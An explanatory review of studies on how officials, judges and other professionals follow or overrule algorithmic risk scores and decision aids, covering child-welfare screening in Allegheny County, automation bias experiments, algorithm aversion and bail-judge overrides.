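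Workers made reasonable decisions about which families to investigate on thousands of referrals with wrong scores, but this did not quickly reveal the fault, and the tool kept producing wrong scores. A worker who disagrees with a score has little reason to suspect a broken database query, because the score doesn't include information from the call and is often a poor guide to a single family. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many scores with the underlying records.

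### Experience with and without the tool

Cheng and Chouldechova examined whether call workers' experience affected how they responded to the score. They divided 76 workers into 11 senior staff, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, 16 junior staff, who had started later and handled at least 300, and 49 temporary staff. After adjusting for the details of the referral, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for senior workers and 1.1 for junior workers. Between scores of 1 and 20, the chance therefore rose by about 15 percentage points for senior workers and 21 for junior workers.

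The less experienced full-time staff stayed slightly closer to the score. Inexperience may not have been the reason, because temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior staff did. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that people who rarely use a tool may rely on it less. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced workers, which could also explain part of the difference.

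Junior workers paid more attention to the score, but this did not seem to make them worse at handling wrong scores. When the displayed score was too low and the referral had no flag, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct. This is somewhat reassuring on the question De-Arteaga and colleagues raised about newer staff. But the junior workers sat beside colleagues who had done the job without a score, and staff in an office where nobody has that experience might respond differently.

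There was a larger difference between junior and senior workers, and it had little to do with the score. At an average score of 13, junior workers were about 6 percentage points less likely than senior workers to investigate a similar referral. Two families with the same score and similar allegations could therefore receive different decisions depending on which worker handled the referral. The study doesn't show which group was right, because it had no reliable measure of what later happened to the children.

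### The effect of a label

In Allegheny, the families with wrong scores differed from the others, so it is hard to isolate the influence of the displayed score. The western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied allows a different comparison. Its tool grouped scores into five categories, from very low to very high, coloured from green to red. Two children whose scores fall just either side of a category boundary have almost the same predicted risk but different labels. If teams treat them differently, the label is probably the reason.

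At the boundary between high and very high, where orange turns to red, investigations became more common and were more often assigned to the more formal type. The two middle boundaries had no clear effect. At the boundary between very low and low, the higher label was associated with fewer investigations, which is hard to explain as a response to the colour. These mixed results are weak evidence that the red label influenced teams, although such an influence would fit the Douglas County transcripts, in which caseworkers paid most attention to extreme scores.

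The study's main comparison, between morning teams with access to the score and afternoon teams without it, is also weaker than it first appears. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a design that would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool was introduced, but they could not separate the two sessions before that date because the timestamps were unreliable. So they compared mornings with afternoons only after the introduction, when the two sessions received somewhat different referrals. Their main estimates use only 6,845 observations, about a twentieth of the full data.

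Even the direction of the difference depends on the sample. In the main sample, investigations were about 6 percentage points less common with the tool, before adjustments. In a broader sample of 12,243, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average scores were the same. The findings that the tool reduced investigations of low-risk families and that its effects faded are therefore tentative.

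### Racial disparities

Officials who can compensate for a broken calculation may also be able to offset unfairness in a working one. Findings on whether officials did this with the Allegheny tool appear to conflict, mainly because the studies make different comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of workers who had the tool with a scenario in which the score alone decided and every child scoring 15 or more was investigated. The original paper reported a gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children of 9 percentage points for workers and 20 for the tool alone. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a GroupLens post by one of the paper's authors, gives corrected figures from an extended analysis. Under the tool alone, 68 per cent of Black children and 50 per cent of white children would have been investigated, a gap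 of 18 points. Workers investigated 50 per cent of Black children and 43 per cent of white children, a gap of 7 points.

Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of many more children in both groups, which is a problem for this comparison. Fogliato and colleagues avoided it by setting the share of referrals investigated in the hypothetical tool-only system equal to the workers' overall share. The racial gap was still larger with the tool alone, at 15 points compared with 9 for the workers. Both studies therefore suggest that the gap would grow if the county removed the workers and based decisions on the tool alone.

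Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap fell by 3.3 points from about 11 when the county gave workers the tool. Fogliato and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with data from 2015 to 2017 and found no change. GroupLens cites a 2019 study in which the gap fell from 9 points to 7.

| Gap in investigation rates, in percentage points | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
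|---|---|---|---|
| GroupLens, corrected figures | 9 (2019 study) | 7 | 18 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 | 8 | not estimated |

The studies group referrals differently. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, compare referrals that include a Black child with all others, while Rittenhouse and colleagues leave out referrals with neither Black nor white children. The studies also disagree less about whether the gap changed after the tool was introduced than "a fall" and "no change" suggest. Fogliato and colleagues had less than a third as many referrals, and their regression estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fall of a few points. Their estimate for flagged referrals pointed towards a narrower gap. None of the three sources found that introducing the tool widened the gap, and the evidence for that is firmer than for any particular size of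 reduction.

A tool can reduce the racial gap in workers' decisions even if its own gap is larger than theirs. Suppose that 40 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 white children have high scores. The tool's own gap is 20 points, which is the gap that would result from investigating all of these children and no others. Before the tool, workers investigate 70 per cent of the high-scoring Black children, 50 per cent of the high-scoring white children and 40 per cent of everyone else. They investigate 52 Black children and 42 white children, a gap of 10 points. The tool then leads them to investigate 70 per cent of high-scoring white children too, and nothing else changes. They now investigate 46 white children, and the gap falls to 6 points.

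The real data partly fit this example. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap fell most among referrals with scores of 18 or more, by 6 points, or about two thirds. They credit the flag, which makes investigation the default and leaves less room for individual judgement. The racial gap also varied less from worker to worker. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found that, among children whose correct scores called for a flag, investigations rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children.

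The fault makes the explanation less certain. Most of the flags that should have appeared in the first 17 months did not, yet workers investigated those referrals just as often as the ones that were flagged. The score itself, or closer attention to family history, may explain part of the effect that Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute to the flag. Their yearly estimates show that the overall gap narrowed sharply in the tool's first year and then partly returned, while the gap among high-scoring referrals stayed smaller.

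Wrong scores also affected the apparent racial gap in investigations. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the displayed score was more often too high for white children than for Black children. Among referrals with the same displayed score, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate those involving Black children. This difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether each score was too high or too low. An auditor who looked only at the displayed scores could have blamed racial bias for some decisions that reflected real differences in the records.

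Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services. They said they read old records for context. A parent's prison sentence ten years ago, for example, might have nothing to do with a current complaint about an unsafe home. A few said they deliberately tried to reduce racial disparities, but most described the reduction as a side effect of looking at the whole case.

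These explanations came years after the decisions in the data, and workers could be mistaken about the tool. One said that "if you're poor and you're on welfare, you're gonna score higher". That may have been true of the first version, but the version in use by 2021 no longer counted public assistance. An official who adjusts for a bias the county has already removed could introduce a new error.

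A county could close the gap by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating white families for no reason, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at probable mistakes. The share of all referrals that the county closed, only for a child to enter foster care within six months, fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 per cent for both groups. Such investigations became more common over the same period among abuse referrals, which the county investigates whatever the score, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement.

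The missed cases could not be checked this way, because the county investigates every abuse referral. Foster care and confirmed allegations also depend on officials' judgement, and Vaithianathan has an interest in the result. Still, the evidence suggests that narrowing the gap did not make either group less safe.

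## Why officials follow wrong advice

Call workers in Allegheny County often made reasonable decisions despite wrong scores, partly because they could read the family's records. Officials who rely on a system's output may never open the records. Suppose a benefits system recommends refusing the van driver's claim because she sent her certificates late, but the postmark on the scanned envelope shows that she sent them on time. An official who accepts the recommendation without opening the scan will miss the mistake and refuse the claim.

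Automation bias leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. Refusing the van driver's claim would be an example. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, if no warning appeared on the screen, an official might decide the claim without noticing that a specialist's report was missing.

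### The cockpit experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring of aircraft. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction for the other 6.

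| Average number of correct responses (rounded) | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the 6 events that it failed to announce. Students without it missed an average of 0.2, so the events were easy to notice. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its 6 wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one followed none.

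The aid still improved accuracy overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, almost exactly as many as the aid got right by itself, so there was augmentation but almost no complementarity. They corrected 5.6 of the aid's errors but responded wrongly to 5 of the events it had right. An evaluator who compared only the totals would see a gain of five events and overlook the 12 on which students did far better without the aid.

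Experience does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights where both types of error were possible. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to remember seeing indications they had expected but that had not been there. An official's sincere memory of checking a file may therefore be weak evidence that she checked it.

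### Failing to look

A person may follow a computer's wrong instruction because she never checked the other evidence, or because she checked it and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. Skitka tried to separate these explanations using three written scenarios and a total of 200 students. In one scenario, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that the first engine is on fire, while the gauges indicate that the second is failing. The students learned how reliable each source was, for example 50 per cent for the computer and 80 per cent for the gauges, and chose which engine to shut down.

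In this scenario, students usually followed the more reliable source, and they showed no general preference for the computer in any of the three scenarios. People gave the gauges due weight when both sources were equally visible, so Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check them. If officials behave the same way, the one who refuses the van driver's claim has never seen the postmark and so has not weighed it against the system's date.

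The other two scenarios suggest that some of the errors of commission in the simulator may instead have come from a preference for acting when in doubt. Students who imagined running a nuclear power plant tended to shut down the reactor whether the computer or the gauges indicated it, especially if a wrong decision could release radiation. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were always to do something, while the gauges often implied that students should do nothing.

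### Workload and trust

People monitor automated systems poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. The review found this problem in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not fix it. The flight simulator experiment fits this pattern, because the joystick needed constant attention. But although students with the aid checked less, they did not follow the target any better than those without it, and they found the work just as difficult.

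The role of trust is less clear. On average, students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, below its true rate of 94 per cent by the same measure, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or felt that it took over some of their responsibility, made more errors of both types (correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). But Skitka asked about these beliefs only after the session, so students who had relied heavily on the aid might have adopted them to explain their own behaviour. The report is also inconsistent about perceived reliability. Its correlations suggest that students who noticed more of the aid's mistakes made fewer errors, but its text states the opposite.

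People may be especially easy to mislead after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product but that actually came from the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent. However, few authorities would keep using a system that was wrong so often.

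A more accurate system gives officials less reason to stay alert. If a system is wrong about 1 claim in 200 and an official handles eight a day, she will encounter one error every 25 working days on average. Her checks on the other 24 days will find nothing, so she may gradually stop making them without being told to, and she will seldom learn what she has missed.

### When relying on a system is reasonable

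An official can accept a wrong recommendation without showing automation bias, because nobody can verify everything. In their classic paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley reserve the word *misuse* for relying on automation too much.

Whether an official relies too much on a system depends on the cost of checking and the cost of an error, as does the choice of which claims she should see. If opening the scanned envelope costs €2 and a wrongful refusal costs €2,000, she should open it when the system misreads more than 1 postmark in 1,000, provided the scan always shows the right date. If errors are rarer than that, she can reasonably rely on the system, although she will occasionally make a mistake she could have prevented. If the check catches only half of the errors, it is worthwhile only when the system misreads more than 1 postmark in 500.

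But once she has seen the postmark, she has specific evidence against the recommendation, and the system's good record is a poor reason to ignore that evidence. A high rate of agreement with a system is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. Researchers also need to know what people would have decided without the advice, as in the flight simulator, or what evidence they had seen when they followed it.

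### Three experiments on teachers' contracts

The experiments described so far involved aircraft, power plants and mammograms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied an administrative decision in the Netherlands. They asked participants to imagine sitting on the board of a secondary school that could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, who were realistic participants because Dutch school boards can include parents and other volunteers. The third used civil servants from national and local government.

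Participants saw a table with a short written evaluation of each teacher from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told each participant, at random, that either an algorithm or a group of consultants had produced the scores, and in both cases described them as 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a negative one. Participants who dismissed the teacher with the 4 were therefore following the score against other evidence.

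| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants did not follow the advice and dismissed the teacher with the negative written evaluation. The first two experiments found no significant difference in how often participants followed the algorithm and the experts. Their combined results allow for only a small difference, from about 2 percentage points less often for the algorithm to about 4 points more often. The civil servants, however, were significantly less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than advice from the experts.

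Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias here as a greater willingness to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gives the same advice. This definition isolates the effect of the source but does not test whether people were right to follow either. Suppose 100 officials receive an algorithm's wrong recommendation to refuse the van driver's claim, and 60 follow it. If 60 of another 100 officials follow the same recommendation from a colleague, the comparison shows no automation bias, although 60 per cent of each group wrongly refused the claim.

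The low percentages in the Dutch experiments suggest that few people obeyed the score blindly, whatever its source, but they don't show that rejecting the score was right. Nobody told participants how accurate the written evaluations were, and a board with a 95 per cent accurate score might do better by following it. Since the teachers were invented, there was no later performance to check the decisions against.

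Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they found so little of the deference seen in aviation because pilots and doctors routinely use reliable automated systems, whereas many of the Dutch participants knew little about what algorithms could do. The presentation of the evidence may also have mattered. The Dutch participants saw the score and the conflicting evaluation side by side, and students in Skitka's scenarios showed no preference for the computer under that arrangement. The experiments therefore show that people pay attention to contrary evidence when it is in front of them, but provide much less evidence about whether an official would search a 40-page file for it.

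### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials might also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. They tested for this in the second and third experiments by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half of the participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and the rest saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

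Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent in the second experiment, 12.3 per cent (about 47 people) dismissed the teacher when she was called El Amrani, and 8.6 per cent (about 35 people) did so when she had a Dutch name. The difference is statistically significant in a test for only the direction the researchers had predicted (p = 0.04), but not in a test for a difference in either direction (p = 0.08).

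The evidence about algorithms in particular is weaker still. When the score came from an algorithm, the two percentages were 11.6 and 10.6, so the name made little difference. Most of the effect came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score, for whom the percentages were 12.9 and 6.2. The difference between the algorithm and expert groups could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably conclude that they found no sign of algorithms making selective adherence worse, but their data cannot establish that it is equally strong for both sources.

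Another weakness of the design is that El Amrani always had the lowest score. Some participants may have been more willing to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan name whatever her score, which would be discrimination but not selective use of advice. A version in which she had a score of 8, or no score, would have helped to tell the two apart.

Some evidence comes from real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges had to consider a risk score before deciding on pretrial release. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant. Because the study compared court records, it cannot rule out that defendants with similar scores differed in ways the judges knew about.

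### After the childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants in the third experiment behaved in the opposite way to the citizens. Of the 1,203 who were of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent dismissed the teacher called El Amrani and 8.3 per cent the one with a Dutch name (p = 0.02). They answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to select cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

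Some of their data support this. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of all participants mentioned the scandal. The 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the human experts' advice (6.9 and 8.8 per cent). The reluctance to follow algorithms therefore seems to have come mainly from people who had heard of their use, though these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

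The scandal is a less certain explanation of how participants treated El Amrani. They were also less likely to dismiss her when human experts had produced the score (7.1 per cent compared with 10.7 per cent), so distrust of algorithms cannot be the whole reason. The scandal may have made them more careful about discrimination in general. They may also have given answers they thought looked fair, especially since the invitation came from a survey panel linked to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this possibility but consider a genuine reaction to the scandal more plausible.

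The researchers surveyed citizens before the scandal peaked and civil servants afterwards, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the scandal from the difference between the two groups. Even if their explanation is right, nobody knows how long the effect lasted, so an authority could not count on a scandal to keep its officials alert for years.

### Advice that fits an official's experience

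An official's expectations about a case may come from years of work rather than from a stereotype. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied how such expectations affected 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

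The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most of them would choose. For example, officers expected cash machine robbers to flee in fast cars by the motorway. The system randomly recommended either the place that fitted this professional intuition or the other one, with or without an explanation. Participants rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

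| Average trust in the recommendation | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation fits officers' intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation conflicts with it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers had more trust in recommendations that fitted their intuition, by about 0.4 points after adjustment (p = 0.003). The explanations made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, although the study was not designed to compare directly how often they followed each type.

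Selten and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, but the officers' reasoning may be partly sound. Suppose an officer judges from experience that there is a 70 per cent chance of the robbers taking the motorway, and the system is right 80 per cent of the time. If the system also predicts the motorway, the chance that it is right rises to 90 per cent. If it predicts the other road, the chance falls to 63 per cent. The officer should trust the system more when it agrees with her, but should still follow it when it does not. The experiment had no correct answers, so it cannot show whether the officers gave their own intuition too much weight.

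This calculation assumes that the officer and the system make unrelated errors. A system trained on past police work may have learned the same mistaken assumptions as the officers. In that case, its agreement adds little. Officers are also least likely to notice errors that come from these shared assumptions. Wildeman and co-authors saw something similar in Douglas County, where no team questioned a score that matched its own assessment.

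The differences in the police experiment were modest. Average trust was above the midpoint of the scale even for recommendations that conflicted with intuition, so the officers did not simply reject them. The researchers had planned a group that received no recommendation but left it out of the analysis because it could not test their hypotheses about trust. That group could have shown how often advice changed an officer's choice.

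### Harsh and lenient mistakes

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 serving teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that came with a plainly wrong proposed score. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The proposed score was always 5 out of 10, but the student deserved either 8, for four correct answers, or 2, for one. Each teacher was randomly told that the score came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then gave their own mark.

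| Average distance from the deserved mark, in points | Score from a colleague | Score from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed score too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Proposed score too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the score at 5 would have been 3 points from the deserved mark. When the score was too harsh, teachers' final marks were further from the deserved mark if they thought an AI system had produced the score. The difference was 0.2 points (14 per cent) in the simple averages, and 0.3 points (22 per cent, p = 0.003) after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics.

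The AI label had no significant effect when the score was too lenient, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

The errors that teachers left uncorrected under both labels were larger than the difference between the two labels. Even when the lenient score supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' marks were still almost 2 points from the deserved mark on average. The comparison with a human source shows no automation bias there, yet most of the original error remained. One likely reason is anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* suggests that a report giving an essay's "AI content" as 87 per cent could have this effect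 before a teacher has read the essay closely. Some teachers may also have deliberately given a weak student extra points, as several commented that they considered illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when marking.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect of the AI label to beliefs about the grader's ability and responsibility. This explanation is hard to assess because they report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both situations, but also that the AI label worked by making a harsh grader seem more competent. The teachers answered questions about the grader after giving their marks, so some may have been justifying those marks.

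The AI label had a clear effect on harsh scores among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among teachers who were older or less confident with technology. These comparisons are uncertain because some estimates overlap, but they give an authority little reason to assume that the staff most confident with technology will be its best reviewers.

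In the van driver's case, the equivalent of a harsh score is a recommendation to refuse. If benefits officials behaved like the Greek teachers, they would correct a system's wrongful refusals slightly less often than they would correct a colleague's. But a teacher can move a mark from 5 to 6, while an official deciding whether to pay a benefit often has no middle option, so the grading results cannot be used to predict how many decisions would change.

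Professional background may also make people less willing to accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the public. Cadets followed incorrect advice from an AI decision-support system in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were still in training and differed from the public in more than their military education, so the comparison does not show why they followed incorrect advice less often.

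### What the experiments leave out

Researchers gave participants different opportunities to discover that the advice might be wrong, which makes it difficult to compare how often people followed it.

| Experiment | Evidence against the advice | Was there a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight simulator | Gauges and map elsewhere on the screen | Yes |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, teachers' contracts | Written evaluation beside the score | No |
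| Selten and colleagues, police | The officer's own experience | No |
| Goulas and colleagues, grading | Checklist of correct and incorrect answers | Yes |

Only the students in the flight simulator had to divide their attention between the evidence and another demanding task. Participants in the Dutch and Greek experiments had the contrary evidence in view and no queue of other cases. Officials would probably miss more errors if they had to search for the evidence. However, nobody in these experiments lost a job or a benefit through a wrong answer, and the reward for completing the Greek survey was a €0.50 donation to charity. Officials might miss fewer errors than the participants did, because a claimant's income is at stake and they may have to defend the decision later.

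Each experiment also took place in a single session, so participants had little time to learn where a system tended to fail, or to get used to a reliable one and stop checking it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more if they work repeatedly with systems that perform well, and they call for experiments with repeated use. Newer work still relies on invented cases. Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026), in *Value alignment in the public sector*, have registered an experiment that will give front-line officials written scenarios and measure their intentions and their willingness to rely on AI.

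The recent experiments with police officers, civil servants, teachers and cadets also tested only how people respond to advice they receive, so none measured errors of omission. If the system doesn't warn that the specialist's report on the van driver is missing, the official has to notice the gap unprompted, whereas a participant who sees a wrong score at least has something to question. There is no comparable evidence on how often officials notice such gaps.

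## Why officials overrule sound advice

Officials can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a system's advice even where it is more accurate than their own judgement, which is called *algorithm aversion*. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey made the term widely known with *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people forecast results such as how well business students would do, and some first watched a statistical model make the same kind of forecast. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts.

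Participants who had not seen the model at work often chose it, so they had no general dislike of algorithms. People seem to lose confidence more quickly in a model they have seen make mistakes than in a person who makes larger ones. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, reported later experiments in which people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. An official's experience with a system may therefore matter more than her attitude to computers. If she once saw it predict a quick recovery for a dying man, she may distrust its later scores, while she never finds out which of her own refusals were mistaken.

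### Three reasons for an override

An official who overrules an accurate system may still have a good reason. Suppose the system recommends refusing the van driver's claim because she will probably recover within two years, and the official grants it anyway:

| Reason for the override | Example | Likely result of a reassessment after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Private information, which the system lacks | The official knows that her operation failed | Still unfit for work, so the override looks right |
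| An aim the system ignores | She cannot work now, which is what the law asks | Fit for work, so the override looks wrong |
| Mistake or prejudice | The official trusts her because she reminds him of his sister | Right no more often than a guess |

The official might write "individual circumstances" in the file in all three cases. Only the outcomes of many such overrides can show whether officials know something useful or are guessing, and only if the outcome measured is the one that matters under the law.

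If an official overrides the system to refuse a claim, the outcome of granting it stays unknown. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders and judges also see their mistakes only when they were lenient. A borrower who is refused a loan, for example, can't show that they would have repaid it. This may push lenders and judges towards harsh decisions.

### Bail judges and their overrides

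The best measurements of overrides come from American criminal courts. Unlike administrators, judges have no manager who can tell them how to decide a case, and their decisions put a person's liberty at stake. But bail decisions are easier to study because the law often gives judges a narrow aim, and records show within months whether a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again.

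Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. A system there scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for those with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges detained 12 per cent of the defendants the system would have released and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

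Some of these overrides happen only because a judge is stricter or more lenient than the system's designers. To measure skill separately, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's choices led to two more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

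The records do not show what detained defendants would have done if released. However, the court assigned judges by shift, so judges working at similar times saw similar defendants, and some judges released almost everyone. Angelova and colleagues used how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate how much there would have been if judges had released every defendant up to a given score.

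Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release, an increase of about 15 per cent. For 69 per cent of the judges, even choosing at random would have worked better. They report the same main findings in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

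The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Given its margin of error, the 69 per cent figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. The study also counts defendants as detained if they could not pay the bail a judge had set, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be cases where a judge misjudged what someone could afford and detained a person she meant to release. The less accurate judges set money bail more often and did particularly badly when they used it.

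About 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. They seem to have differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to demographic facts, particularly race. They also more often set conditions for release, such as drug treatment or supervision. The less accurate judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct.

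One test came close to isolating plain mistakes by tracking judges after they heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case gave them almost no information about the next defendants, but the less accurate judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The more accurate judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, and the smaller drop could be chance.

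These judges worked much like officials deciding from a file. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and seldom asked the defendant anything. This gave them few chances to learn information the system lacked, which may be one reason so few of them improved on it. An official who phones the van driver's surgeon is more likely to learn such information.

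### When overruling the tool was reasonable

In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, the tool recommended cash bail too often. In the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in roughly 30 per cent of cases, and only about 6 percentage points less often when she could see them. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

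Whether the judge did better overall depends partly on how serious one considers each type of error. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.8 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, the evidence favours the judge. Below that ratio, the evidence is inconclusive, although no ratio the researchers tried favoured the tool.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend cash bail too often. A judge who overrides such a tool corrects its threshold, even if she is no better than the tool at judging which defendants are riskier. A benefits official who grants many claims just above the refusal threshold could also be correcting a threshold that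 is set wrongly.

The Dane County tool may also have ranked people poorly. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the summary of the trial's final report, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the share of people who missed court rose only modestly with the score. The tool did change decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent were released without having to pay when the tool was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. But new criminal activity followed in 28 per cent of all cases with the tool and 27 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested, so neither following nor overruling the tool could have changed much.

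### Aims that the score leaves out

Judges may pursue several aims at once when sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when judges in Virginia received predictions of future offending. The judges responded to the scores. In an early estimate presented by Doleac (2019), defendants just above the cut-off for low risk were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than those just below it. But judges also systematically departed from the recommendations, and the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

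Their working paper found that one pattern in these departures was leniency towards young defendants. Youth raised the risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would call this leniency a prediction error, but the judges may have known the risk and cared about something else as well. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their own method hard to apply to sentencing.

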